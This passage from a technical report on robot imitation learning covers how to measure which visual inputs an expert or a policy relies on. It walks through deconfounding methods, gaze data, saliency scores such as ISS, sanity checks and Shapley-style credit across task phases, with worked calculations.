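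Expert answers, however, did not help in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. For someone who wants to know what the expert relies on, reward is the imperfect proxy. The reward version finds the inputs that let a policy score well, which need not be the ones the expert uses. An expert who always takes a needless detour round the bowl relies on the bowl, but the mask with the highest reward may leave it out.

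The experts in these experiments were also programs, which can answer any number of questions. A person may find it hard to say how fast each joint should move in a still image, so it's probably better to give them the controls at that point and record what they do. Even then, the mask gives only a yes or no for each input, so we still need to measure how much the expert relies on it.

### Randomising the starting scene

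An expert can usually demonstrate a task from a scene that someone else has arranged. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* to build a method that needs neither answers from the expert nor a reward.

They distinguish the state variables, which are the true quantities that govern the system, from the features that a β-VAE extracts from the image. They start each demonstration from a random state and then decide which features to hide from the policy. They keep a feature if at least one state variable is statistically dependent both on the feature's value at the start and on one of the expert's actions within the next H steps. Otherwise they hide it. They test for dependence with Hoeffding's D, a statistic between −0.5 and 1 that is above zero when two quantities are related. Each demonstration supplies one pair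 of values for the test.

Suppose an assistant puts the cup and the bowl in independent random places before every demonstration. The cup's position is then related to the expert's reach, and the bowl's position is related to the feature that encodes the bowl. No variable is related to both the reach and the feature, so the rule hides the bowl. If the assistant had kept the cup and bowl side by side, the cup's position would have been related to both, and the rule would have kept the bowl.

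This second outcome is why Pfrommer and colleagues call the rule conservative, meaning that it should err towards keeping a feature. If a feature influences the expert, some state variable influences the feature and, through it, the expert's action. That variable is related to both, so the rule keeps the feature. The proof requires an unlimited number of demonstrations. The rule can also keep a nuisance feature, if that feature is related to a state variable that affects the expert by another route. The rule is applied only to features at the start, because almost everything after the first moment has a shared history and the rule would hide almost nothing. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that randomising the start never loses a correct decision to hide a feature, and in some systems makes one possible.

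The guarantee assumes that the expert uses only features that reflect the true state. Suppose an expert responded to a coloured square in the corner of the screen, and the square's first colour was random. No state variable would be related to the colour, so the rule would hide the square and miss the expert's reliance on it. The method therefore cannot show that a particular expert meets this assumption.

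It also assumes that the expert uses the inputs in the same way throughout, but a person might look for the cup first and then the shelf. If H covers the whole demonstration, the later actions can still reflect the shelf's starting position. With a short H, the rule could hide the shelf.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and a square in the corner of the image turns green or red according to the last force on the cart. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, and the position of a red dot in the corner shows the last two torques. On both tasks, the policies with automatic masks did much better than plain behaviour cloning and came close to policies trained with the corner painted white by hand. A gap remained on Reacher, probably because the β-VAE had not fully separated the dot from the rest of the image.

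The expert was again a program, and it supplied 1,000 demonstrations for CartPole and 2,000 for Reacher. A person spending one minute on each demonstration would need almost 17 hours for the CartPole set.

### Asking the expert to point

Asking people what they are paying attention to takes far less time. Dai and colleagues, who supplied the scenario of the cup and the bowl, designed CIVIL for this. Before a demonstration, the teacher sticks small cubes on the objects that matter. Codes printed on the cubes let a camera track their positions. While demonstrating, the teacher describes the task aloud, for example "pick up the cup". A segmentation model, which finds the part of an image that matches a phrase, then draws a box round each object the teacher has named or marked.

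In the first phase of training, the software blacks out everything outside the boxes, and the policy learns from what is left. Some of the policy's internal features must also reproduce the positions of the markers. In the second phase, another network learns to compute the same features from the full images. The software paints the markers out of the training images so that the policy can't learn to depend on them, and the finished robot needs no markers or speech.

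In simulation, the robot had to pick up a red block that had appeared only on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the centre as well, while each competing method succeeded less than 20% of the time. On a real arm, the researchers built correlations into the demonstrations, such as always placing a bowl in front of the cup, and removed them in the tests. CIVIL did better than both competing methods on all four tasks.

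Ten people also taught the real arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave on average about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. Plain cloning trained on seven minutes of ordinary demonstrations succeeded in about 40% of tests, while CIVIL trained on seven minutes of demonstrations with markers and speech succeeded in over 77%.

These results show that the extra information was worth the time, but they are weaker evidence that people pointed to what they actually used. Marker positions also teach the network to locate things precisely, and Dai and colleagues credit them with part of the gain. In the ten-person study, plain cloning failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests, against 15% for CIVIL. Confusion about which object to pick up doesn't obviously explain that difference, because the cup always started in the same place.

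CIVIL's mathematical model assumes that people act only on the features they have in mind for the task, and its training method relies on people to identify those features. The paper acknowledges that a teacher may forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one, and that people use some visual cues subconsciously. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, so they may have been better than most people at guessing what a robot needs to know.

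A box around an object also doesn't show which of its properties matter. A person who says "the cup" might be using its outline, its handle or the red band around it. An assessor should ask about properties and stages separately, and ask which objects the person ignored, because an unmentioned object could be either irrelevant or forgotten.

### Recording where the expert looks

*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), the largest gaze dataset discussed here, records the eye movements of four amateur players on 20 Atari games. It contains 117 hours of play, with about 7.9 million actions and 328 million usable gaze samples, recorded at 1,000 samples per second. The eye tracker's average error at the end of a session was 0.4 degrees of visual angle, or just over half a centimetre on a screen 65 cm wide.

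The timing needs as much care as the accuracy. People take about 250 to 300 milliseconds to react to what they see. In one Breakout example at the normal speed of 60 frames per second, the player's move came 17 frames after the image the player was reacting to, so a recording would pair the move with the wrong image. The Atari-HEAD games therefore paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, though players could hold a key down to run the game at 20 frames per second. The pauses also gave players time to look around. In one simple scene from Frostbite, a player looked at one spot and decided in 217 milliseconds, while a complicated scene took several eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds.

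A robot whose camera runs at 30 frames per second has the same problem, since the expert's reaction time covers eight or nine frames. Few manipulation tasks can be paused halfway to avoid this, and someone with unlimited time may look at things they would ignore at full speed. It's therefore safer to match gaze to actions over a window of time than frame by frame.

Even with perfect timing, an eye tracker would miss some of what an expert relies on. Psychologists distinguish overt attention, in which people look at what they are attending to, from covert attention, in which they attend to something without looking at it. An eye tracker records only overt attention. An expert may also remember where the shelf is, or see the edge of the table in peripheral vision. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, conclude that a person's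 gaze is a sufficient but not a necessary sign that a feature is important.

Even calling a glance "sufficient" evidence that a feature is important is too strong if "important" means that the action depends on the feature. People may glance at the bowl because it is new or shiny, or to check that it is out of the way. In the last case, they would rely on the bowl in another scene but not in this one.

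Saran and colleagues respond to the missing covert attention with a coverage measure, which is meant to penalise an agent for neglecting what the person looked at but not for attending to other things as well. If P is the map of human gaze and Q the map of the agent's attention, the measure is

coverage = Σ P log( (P + ε) / (Q + ε) )

where the sum is over image regions and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Lower values mean better coverage.

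Suppose the expert looks only at the cup. A policy with all its attention on the cup scores 0, one that divides it equally between the cup and the bowl scores log 2, or 0.69, and one with a tenth on the cup scores 2.30. Attention to the bowl raises the score because the map sums to 1, so the cup's share shrinks. But the score would also be 0.69 if the other half went to the edge of the table, which the expert might well be attending to without looking at it. Coverage can therefore show that a policy neglects the cup, but not that the bowl is a nuisance.

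Saran and colleagues applied the measure to six games, using 100 images from each. The agents were programs trained by reinforcement learning, and the gaze maps came from a network trained to predict human gaze. Average scores ranged from 1.72 to 3.55 when the gaze map and the agent were for the same game, and from 3.13 to 14.61 when they were for different games. Every gaze map matched the agent for its own game best, but sometimes by a small margin. The Phoenix gaze map scored 3.55 with the Phoenix agent and 3.59 with the Ms. Pac-Man agent.

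They also added the measure to the training objective. When they drew the player's previous action on the screen as a digit, average game scores fell by 34.0% for policies trained with gaze and by 47.8% for policies trained without it. The smaller fall suggests that gaze contains useful information about what is relevant, but it is still large. GABRIL and GazeAct also train on gaze.

### Labels from an analyst or a model

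The least demanding option for the expert is to have another person or a program decide what matters. An analyst can mark the relevant objects in each recording, a segmentation model can find everything in a given category, or a simulator can label regions by a fixed rule, as in *Embodied Interpretability*. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, to decide what matters.

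The model first looks at 25 frames from a demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects that might appear. An object detector then searches every frame for them. The software splits the recording wherever the set of visible objects changes. It gives the model the first frame of each part, along with the list of objects and the expert's action, and the model selects the objects that were important for choosing that action. If the model reports that something important is missing from the list, the detector searches again. The output is a map with a blurred spot on each selected object and fainter spots where the objects were in the last few frames. Training then penalizes the policy for network activity outside the spots.

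Gong and colleagues judged the labels by how well the resulting policies performed, and did not compare them directly with human labels or gaze. On a real robot arm, their policies succeeded in 28 of 40 trials, against 8 of 40 for plain cloning. With distracting objects in the background, they succeeded in 13 of 20, against 1 of 20. In the CARLA driving simulator, they scored 62.4 on the training routes and 30.2 on new ones, while plain cloning scored 47.8 and 12.2. The policies also beat the best method that used human gaze by about two points, but the standard errors on their own scores were 3.9 and 2.8, so the lead is too small to conclude that the model's labels are better than gaze.

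A policy's success is a poor check on its labels, as one of the paper's comparisons shows. When the maps omitted the fading spots from earlier frames, the policy scored 49.8 on the training routes, only two points above plain cloning. Most of the benefit on those routes came with the spots. A good score may therefore depend as much on how the software draws the map as on whether the model chose the right objects.

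The detector also could not find the robot's gripper, so the team had to train another detector for it. The model updates its choice of relevant objects only when the set of visible objects changes, so a pedestrian it labels irrelevant on the pavement may keep that label after stepping into the road.

Even a perfect detector would not show what the expert relies on. An expert with a poor view of the cup might look at the bowl instead and reach the usual distance to one side of it. As long as the cup and bowl stay together, the recordings and labels would look the same as if the expert had relied on the cup. The labels come from the labeller's beliefs about how a competent person would do the task. Knowing the expert's action doesn't help the labeller much, because "the cup" is a plausible explanation either way.

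Such beliefs may be what a safety assessor needs, because a robot should not copy an expert's bad habits. But an assessment that uses them compares the policy with a standard rather than with the expert.

### Testing the evidence

The assessor can test any source before using it. One inexpensive test is to have two experts classify the same objects independently. Suppose each marks 4 of 20 objects as relevant, and they agree on 18, or 90%. Two people who each marked 4 objects at random would agree on 68% on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

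A low kappa may reflect real differences between experts rather than a mistake by one of them. One expert may find cups by their outlines and another by their red bands, as in the earlier example. The policy may also have learned from both, just as CIVIL's ten-person study pooled its participants' recordings. The assessor should then report a range of expert reliance, because an average may not describe any of the experts.

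Repeating a question shows how much of an answer is noise. The assessor can present the same scene several times, mixed in with other scenes, and measure the spread of the expert's actions. With a vision-language model, the assessor can repeat the query, reword it and change the order of the objects. Reliable answers must be consistent, but consistency isn't enough, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

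The decisive test is to move an object thought to be irrelevant and record what the expert does. The specification already gives the distance to move the bowl (10 cm, without contact) and the threshold (1 cm). The assessor prepares four kinds of scene (nothing moved, bowl moved, cup moved, both moved) and presents each ten times, in random order. The expert should not know which object is being tested and should work through the same camera view as in the original demonstrations. At half a minute each, the 40 reaches take 20 minutes.

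Suppose the expert's reaches in an unchanged scene have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The difference between two averages of ten reaches then has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/10), or 0.22 cm, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.44 cm. If moving the bowl shifts the average reach by 0.1 cm, the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.54 cm. This is well inside the threshold, so the assessor can treat the bowl as a nuisance input for this range of scenes. With only two reaches per scene, the interval would be almost ±1 cm, and the same shift would be inconclusive.

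The scenes with a moved cup are a check on the trial, because the expert's reach should shift by about 10 cm in them. If it doesn't, perhaps because the expert has begun to repeat the movement from memory, then the lack of response to the bowl isn't evidence that the expert doesn't rely on it.

A twenty-minute test is practical for one bowl, but not for every object, shadow and reflection in a kitchen. Labels, gaze and the expert's own account can help the assessor decide what to test. The assessor should also test a random sample of the items that all these sources indicate are irrelevant, because any cue that the sources all missed would otherwise go undetected. If the expert turns out not to rely on any of ten items drawn at random from a long list, up to about 26% of the list could still matter, at 95% confidence.

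## Measuring what the policy relies on at a single moment

The expert's 40 reaches took 20 minutes. A VLA can process 40 altered images in a few seconds, so an assessor can test a policy on far more inputs than would be practical with a person. Choosing what to alter is difficult because the pixels in a camera image aren't labelled as cups or bowls. Most methods therefore score every region of the image, and the assessor must then match the regions to objects.

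### Attention, gradients and perturbation

Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, because a transformer already computes them. The network splits its input into tokens, such as small patches of the image, and gives each token a list of numbers called its value. It then updates each token with an average of the values, weighted by the attention weights. An attention map shows only the weights, not the values. Suppose the part of the network that produces the action gives the wall a weight of 0.9 and the cup 0.1, but the wall's value is 0 and the cup's value is its position. The average is a tenth of the cup's position. If the next layer multiplies it by ten, the action depends only on the cup, even though 90% of the attention is on the wall.

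Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Foresight Actionable*, studied a humanoid robot that predicts future video frames and derives its actions from them. When the robot had to put a banana in a box with its right hand, an attention map showed much of the network's attention on the idle left hand and the table. They treated this odd result only as a clue, then altered the network's internal activity to see what changed the action.

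Gradients come closer to measuring reliance. A gradient is the slope of the action with respect to each input. For the policy that weights the cup and bowl equally, it is 0.5 for each, which equals the policy's reliance per centimetre. In a deep network, however, the slope is accurate only for tiny changes in the input. For example, a policy might stop the arm when a warning lamp is brighter than half its maximum. At full brightness the slope is close to zero, yet switching the lamp off would set the arm moving. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one, which helps detect the lamp's effect. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image to remove speckle. Neither method predicts what happens when the bowl moves 10 cm, because that changes thousands of pixels at once by large amounts.

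Perturbation follows the definition of reliance most directly, because it involves altering a region, running the policy again and measuring how far the action moves. It is the only one of the three methods that supports a claim about reliance by itself, and that claim applies only to the alteration made.

People often choose between these methods by how sensible the pictures look. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study of game-playing agents, left out gradient maps partly because they may highlight regions with no task-relevant objects. But an agent may be using those regions, and an assessor needs to know whether it is. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) gives a reason for caution about intuitive-looking maps. Of three kinds of cloned policy, the one without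 memory had the most intuitive saliency maps, but the other two coped better with changed backgrounds.

### The Interventional Significance Score, line by line

The Interventional Significance Score (ISS) adapts *RISE* (2018), a method for image classifiers that dims random parts of a picture and records the classifier's confidence. As *Explaining by Removing* notes, a pixel's RISE score is the average prediction when that pixel is visible. Zhang and colleagues instead average the change in a robot's action when a region is hidden. At each chosen moment, their algorithm works as follows.

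1. Draw N random masks on a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell is 1 (keep) with probability p and 0 (hide) otherwise. Enlarge the masks to the size of the image.
2. Make a blurred copy of the image.
3. Run the policy on the original image and store its action, a*.
4. For each mask, combine original pixels where the mask is 1 with blurred pixels where it is 0, and run the policy on the result.
5. Compute δ, the squared distance between the new action and a*.
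6. Add δ to the running total of every region that the mask hid. Visible regions get nothing.
7. Divide each total by N(1 − p), the number of masks expected to hide any one region.

Hiding random sets of regions, instead of one at a time, also picks up redundant cues, such as two camera views of the same cup. Suppose the action shifts by 10 cm only when both views are hidden, and the masks hide each view independently 30% of the time. If a region's score is the average squared shift over the masks that hide it, each view scores 0.3 × 10², or 30, because 30% of the masks that hide one view also hide the other. An irrelevant region scores 0.09 × 10², or 9, because 9% of all masks hide both views.

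The proof that the score is unbiased is short. Let m be 1 if a mask keeps region i and 0 if it hides it. The mask adds (1 − m)δ to the region's total, which is zero with probability p and δ otherwise. On average it adds (1 − p) times the average δ among masks that hide the region. N masks add N times as much, and dividing by N(1 − p) leaves

E[score of region i] = E[δ | region i is hidden].

This holds for any N, provided that masks hide regions completely or not at all. In practice it holds only approximately, because enlarging the grid smooths the edges of the cells. But the estimate is unbiased for a different quantity from the one the paper defines. The paper's definition replaces a single region with an average patch and leaves the rest alone, while the algorithm blurs the region and hides others at the same time.

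Zhang and colleagues also argue against dividing by the number of masks that actually hid the region, calling it biased and noisier. That seems to be wrong when the masks are independent and all-or-nothing. Dividing by the actual count is then also unbiased, as long as at least one mask hides the region, and it can be much steadier than dividing by the expected count. If δ is 100 whenever a mask hides the cup, dividing by the actual count always gives 100. Dividing by an expected count of 30 gives 117 if 35 masks hid the cup, and 83 if 25 did.

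The proof also measures δ from the correct action, while the algorithm measures it from the policy's own action on the original image. The algorithm's version is the right one for reliance, because measuring from the correct action would give an inaccurate policy high scores even for regions it ignored.

### Squared error and the two routes round a bowl

The definition of ISS uses the KL divergence, but step 5 uses a squared distance. To connect them, suppose the policy's actions follow a bell curve with mean μ and the same fixed variance σ² in each of d dimensions, and that hiding a region moves the mean to μ′. The KL divergence is the average, over actions a from the original curve, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. The constants in front of the densities cancel, which leaves

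log ratio = ( ‖a − μ′‖² − ‖a − μ‖² ) / 2σ².

The average of ‖a − μ‖² is dσ², and the average of ‖a − μ′‖² is dσ² + ‖μ − μ′‖². They differ by ‖μ − μ′‖², so the KL divergence is ‖μ − μ′‖² / (2σ²). Because σ is constant, ranking regions by the squared distance gives the same order as ranking them by the KL divergence.

Zhang and colleagues tested ISS on π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. π0.5 uses flow matching, which transforms random numbers into an action, instead of producing a fixed bell curve. *CARF* (2026) describes how such policies move noise towards the expert's distribution of actions, which can have several peaks.

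For example, suppose a bowl is straight ahead, and the policy passes 10 cm to the left or right of it equally often, with a spread of 1 cm around each route.

| Effect of hiding a region | Squared change in the average action (cm²) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Policy always heads straight for the bowl | 0 | 49.3 |
| Policy goes left 90% of the time instead of 50% | 64 | 0.5 |

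The squared change misses the collision and exaggerates the mild shift in preference. The bell-curve formula would turn 64 into a KL divergence of 32. Comparing single actions, as the algorithm does, causes a different problem if each run starts from fresh random numbers. Even if the hidden region has no effect, the two runs take opposite routes half the time, 20 cm apart, so the average squared change is about 200.

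*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its tests of π0.5 by starting both runs from the same random numbers. A region with no effect then scores zero, and one that sends the robot into the bowl scores about 100. An assessor should do the same and average the scores over several sets of random numbers. The result measures how far the actions move, though it is no longer a KL divergence.

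Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut needs a policy with one dominant route, and they plot gripper paths from four tasks to support that assumption. But the plots show recorded episodes, not the spread of actions the policy would produce from one image. Running the policy 20 times on the same image and looking for clusters in its actions would be an easy way to check whether one route dominates.

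The squared distance also mixes different kinds of output. Each action consists of seven joint angles and a command to open or close the gripper. π0.5 predicts 16 steps at a time, but the robot executes only eight. I would convert the joint angles into centimetres of gripper movement, report the gripper command separately, and leave out the steps the robot never executes.

### The validity tests and the cost

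In the main test, Zhang and colleagues altered only the nuisance regions of images from 1,000 recorded episodes, by adding texture, warping the image or blurring random blocks. They then correlated the change in the saliency map with the change in the action, because a map that follows the policy's behaviour should change most when the action does. The correlations for texture, warping and blurring were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS; 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention weights; and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 for a third method, which scores each patch by the length of its vector inside the network.

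This is decent evidence that ISS follows the policy more closely than the two alternatives. But the attention weights came from the last block of the image encoder, before the network combines the image with the instruction or produces an action. They could not have shown which patches the action-producing part used, so the comparison is weak evidence about attention in general. One of the three perturbations also used the same kind of mask and blur as ISS. Finally, the test would not detect a map that changes at the right times but highlights the wrong region.

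In a second test, the team took the 200 episodes in which noise over the whole image had disturbed the actions least, added noise to the nuisance regions, and measured the similarity between the maps before and after. ISS scored 0.995 out of 1, but stable maps were to be expected in episodes chosen this way.

One ordinary run of the policy took 0.079 seconds. ISS took 5.18 seconds with 100 masks, about 66 times as long, and 10.35 seconds with 200. π0.5 chose new actions 2.5 times a second in these experiments, so scoring every decision in a ten-second episode with 100 masks would take a little over two minutes. ISS is therefore too slow to supervise a moving robot, but fast enough for an assessment carried out beforehand.

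### The missing baseline and the two meanings of p

Suppose a policy relies only on the cup, which fills one of the grid's 49 cells. Hiding the cup shifts the action by 10 cm, and hiding anything else has no effect. Each mask hides 30% of the cells.

The cup's score is 10², or 100. A patch of wall scores 30, because 30% of the masks that hide it also hide the cup. Zhang and colleagues say this offset doesn't matter for ranking regions, and they are right, because the cup still ranks first. But it distorts each region's share of the total. The other 48 cells add up to 1,440, so the cup has only 6.5% of the total score, and anyone who reads the map as a breakdown of the policy's reliance would attribute 93.5% of it to the wrong cells.

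Subtracting the average δ over all masks, which is 30 here, removes the offset. The cup then scores 70 and everything else scores zero. The paper defines the Nuisance Mass Ratio by shares of total mass in one place and by the highest-scoring pixels in another. The offset affects only the first version.

The offset also makes different maps look alike. For example, another policy might rely only on a bowl in a different cell. The cosine similarity (the measure used in the noise test) between its uncentred map and this policy's is 0.91, and would be 0.996 if the masks hid 70% of the cells. After centring, the similarity is zero. A similarity of 0.995 between uncentred maps is therefore weak evidence that the maps match.

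Even a centred score is noisy with 100 masks. In the same example, the wall cells' scores vary by chance around their expected 30, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and about three of the 48 will score above 45. A weak but real influence would be hard to distinguish from this chance variation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid when it applied RISE to images of manufactured parts. Running 4,000 masks on π0.5 would take about three and a half minutes per moment.

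It is also unclear how much of the image the masks hid. The algorithm and proofs define p as the probability of keeping a region, but the paper's comparison of settings calls it a masking ratio. The chosen value, 0.3, could therefore mean that the masks blurred 70% of the image or 30% of it. Zhang and colleagues' project page repeats "p = 0.3" without clarifying it. The results of the comparison don't settle the question either, because more blurring should change the action more, but the reported changes neither rise nor fall steadily with p.

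If 0.3 was the fraction hidden, dividing by N(1 − p) makes every score 3/7 of what it should be. This doesn't change rankings or shares, but the amount of blurring affects what the score measures, since blurring a cup in an otherwise clear image is a different test from blurring it in an image that is already mostly blurred. Anyone who reuses the method should state the fraction hidden in words and choose it differently. The team picked the setting that changed the policy's actions least, which favours gentle masks but doesn't necessarily produce accurate maps.

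### What to put in place of the hidden region

Whatever replaces the hidden region can distort the measurement. It may create an image unlike anything in the demonstrations, so that the policy reacts to the unfamiliar image rather than to the loss of the cup. Or it may leave the important information in place.

Blur has the second problem with large, plain areas, because a blurred white wall is still a white wall. The robot that pulled books from a shelf chose its motion partly by the colour of the background, yet ISS could easily give that background a score near zero. This is a serious gap in a method for finding reliance on nuisance regions. Replacing the wall with grey or with the average colour of the data set would reveal the reliance, but the image would look less like those the robot was trained on.

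Qiu and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They disturbed the network's internal activity where the hand meets the object, then disturbed an area of background, and divided the first change in action by the second. They kept the policy and the tasks the same.

| Replacement for the internal activity | Effect of the hand-object region relative to the background |
|---|---|
| Average value | 8.41 |
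| Zero | 1.95 |
| Shuffled | 0.99 |
| Swapped with activity from outside the region | 8.36 |

In the first row, the policy looks well grounded, and in the third it looks insensitive to the object's position. The paper's most striking picture, in which a bystander in the background influences the action most, uses the average value, so it can't be typical of a policy with a ratio of 8.41.

Choosing a replacement by its benchmark score doesn't solve the problem, because the score depends on how the benchmark itself obscures the screen. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) started from a completely obscured game screen and uncovered pixels in order of their supposed importance. With a good map, the agent's original output should return quickly. For Pac-Man, maps made by covering patches in black scored 3.08 when the rest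 of the screen was black, against 0.53 for random maps. When random noise obscured the screen instead, they scored 0.54, against 0.85 for random maps. Maps made with grey patches showed the reverse pattern. The results for blurring also depended on the test, although researchers had adopted it partly to avoid depending on a colour.

An assessor should try at least three replacements for each region, such as blur, the average colour and a patch from another recording of the same scene. A region that ranks high under all of them is a good candidate for something the policy relies on. Where the rankings differ, they may show what kind of information matters. For example, a wall that scores zero when blurred but high when replaced with grey probably matters for its colour.

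### Checking the map against a known answer

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two standard checks. In the first, the team replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back, and recomputed the map each time. In the second, they trained a copy of the network on shuffled labels. If a map barely changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative slopes, failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Integrated gradients fell in between, since the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network. For a robot, the equivalent of shuffling labels is to train a copy of the policy on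 demonstrations that pair actions with the wrong images.

Huber and colleagues repeated the first check on four Atari agents. RISE passed, which is encouraging for ISS, but a blur method that measured the squared change across all the agent's outputs depended little on the final layer. The fault largely disappeared when they counted only the action the agent chose, so the cause was the formula rather than the blur. ISS also sums squared changes across outputs. This matters less for a robot arm, which executes all its joint commands together instead of choosing one, but it is still a good reason to run the check, and none of the four main experiments on ISS does so.

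A random network also provides a baseline. In the study of game-playing agents by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, saliency maps already correlated with human attention at 0.170 before training, because bright or moving objects affect even a random network. The correlation rose to 0.320 after training, and only that increase is evidence that the agents learned to look in the right places.

Passing these checks doesn't show that a map is correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. It recommends testing maps on tasks like this, where the right answer is known in advance.

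An assessor can test a saliency method on a robot policy by planting a shortcut. The assessor adds a small coloured square to a corner of every training image and trains two copies of the policy, one with colours that indicate the expert's next movement and one with random colours. Because a network may ignore a planted cue, the assessor then changes the colour by hand to confirm that the first policy's action changes with it and the second's does not. The saliency method should rank that corner first only for the first policy. ISS may well miss a large, plain square, since blurring leaves its colour intact.

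### From a bright region to a claim about the bowl

Even an accurate map shows only where the important pixels are. If the bowl's region scores high, the policy may be using the bowl's position, its colour, or the fact that it hides part of the table. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps and found further evidence for only three.

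In Breakout, a player clears bricks with a ball. Saliency maps often highlight a gap in the wall of bricks, and a popular claim is that the agent has learned to aim for it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the gap. They changed the state of the game rather than the pixels, so the game could really produce the new screen. The highlighted area did not reliably follow the gap. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but poor at confirming them.

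For robots, Liu and colleagues offer a way to do the confirming without running the robot. Their GroundFscore uses two kinds of realistic edit. A null edit, such as adding an object away from the path of the grasp, should leave the action alone. A causal edit, such as moving the target, should change the action by a known amount, which they get from two expert recordings that start in the same state. The score combines R, the policy's average response to null edits divided by the size of the original action, with S, the fraction of the required change that it makes after causal edits:

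GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A high R indicates over-reliance, and a low S indicates under-reliance. For the evenly weighted policy with the cup 20 cm away, moving the bowl by 10 cm shifts the action by 5 cm, so R is 5/20, or 0.25. Moving the cup by 10 cm also shifts the action by 5 cm, so S is 0.5, and the score is 0.6. A policy that ignores both objects has a perfect R of zero, but its S is also zero, so its score is zero. Because S counts only movement in the required direction, a policy that moves away from the cup also scores zero.

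On a real robot that put objects into containers, π0.5 scored 0.28 for visual edits after ordinary training. A version without the wrist camera went for a distracting object held near the wrist in 12% of trials, down from 68%, but it scored only 0.16 because it lacked information it needed to find the right object.

The score depends on the cup's distance as well as on the policy. If the cup is 10 cm away instead of 20, the same 5 cm response to the bowl gives an R of 0.5, and the score falls to 0.5. To compare the policy with the expert, it is better to report the responses to the bowl and to the cup separately, in centimetres.

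## Measuring reliance over a whole task

Even a response measured in centimetres covers only one moment, and the size of a change in one action doesn't reliably show how much harm it does. Suppose a policy closes 20% of the remaining distance to the cup at every step. If a reflection pushes the gripper 5 cm off course with 20 steps to go, the error shrinks to 5 × 0.8²⁰, or about 0.06 cm, before the fingers close. A push of only 1.5 cm just before they close leaves no time for correction, so the error exceeds the 1 cm tolerance in the specification. Extra steps don't correct the error from a lasting influence. If the bowl stays 10 cm out of place, the evenly weighted policy aims 5 cm away from the cup at every step and moves ever closer to the wrong point.

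The timing effect also appears in experiments. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran a vision-only policy on a simulated assembly task, replacing its actions for ten steps at a time with those of a policy that also used proprioception (the robot's sensing of its own joints and gripper). The swap made little difference while the arm was moving steadily forward, but noticeably reduced performance when the arm was locating the base or fitting the parts together. Large changes in the robot's path can also be harmless over a whole run. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports that VLAs that succeed despite perturbed inputs may take substantially different paths.

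Distinguishing these cases requires a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions affect its later inputs, rather than an open-loop test, which feeds it recorded inputs. But success is binary, and a policy that follows the bowl may succeed until someone moves the bowl far enough, so the assessor should record the actions as well as the outcome.

### Crediting each input in each phase

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Jinwoong Kim and Sangjin Park measure how much each input contributes to success at each stage of a task. They test OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the open-source model OpenVLA that plans eight actions at a time. Their method has six steps.

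1. Run the policy with all its inputs intact, and keep one successful run as the reference.
2. Split the reference run into phases wherever the robot's movement changes. For each component of the action, compare the average before a candidate boundary with the average after it, in standard deviations. Multiply the difference by √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of steps on either side, and accept the boundary if the result exceeds 5. With 40 steps on each side, the averages must differ by about 1.1 standard deviations. Then move the boundary to the nearest step at which the policy takes in new inputs.
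3. Pair each phase with each of four inputs: the scene camera, the wrist camera, proprioception and the instruction. Five phases give 20 pairs.
4. Leave some pairs intact and replace the input in the rest. An average image replaces the camera's image, an average reading replaces proprioception, and an empty text replaces the instruction.
5. Run the task again from the same start. The policy receives fresh observations, so it sees whatever its altered actions have done to the scene. Record whether it succeeds.
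6. Restore the pairs one at a time in a random order, and note how much each adds to success. A pair's average contribution over 128 random orders estimates its Shapley value.

Two pairs are enough to show why the order matters. The success rates below are invented.

| Inputs left intact | Success if the policy needs both | Success if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Scene camera while reaching | 10% | 90% |
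| Wrist camera while grasping | 40% | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

If the policy needs both cameras, the scene camera adds 10 points when restored first and 50 when restored second, so its Shapley value is 30. The wrist camera adds 40 points when restored first and 80 when restored second, so its value is 60. The two values add up to the full 90 points. If either camera is enough, the one restored first adds 90 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 45. Replacing one pair at a time would take less work, but it would give both cameras zero when either is enough, as it would with other redundant inputs.

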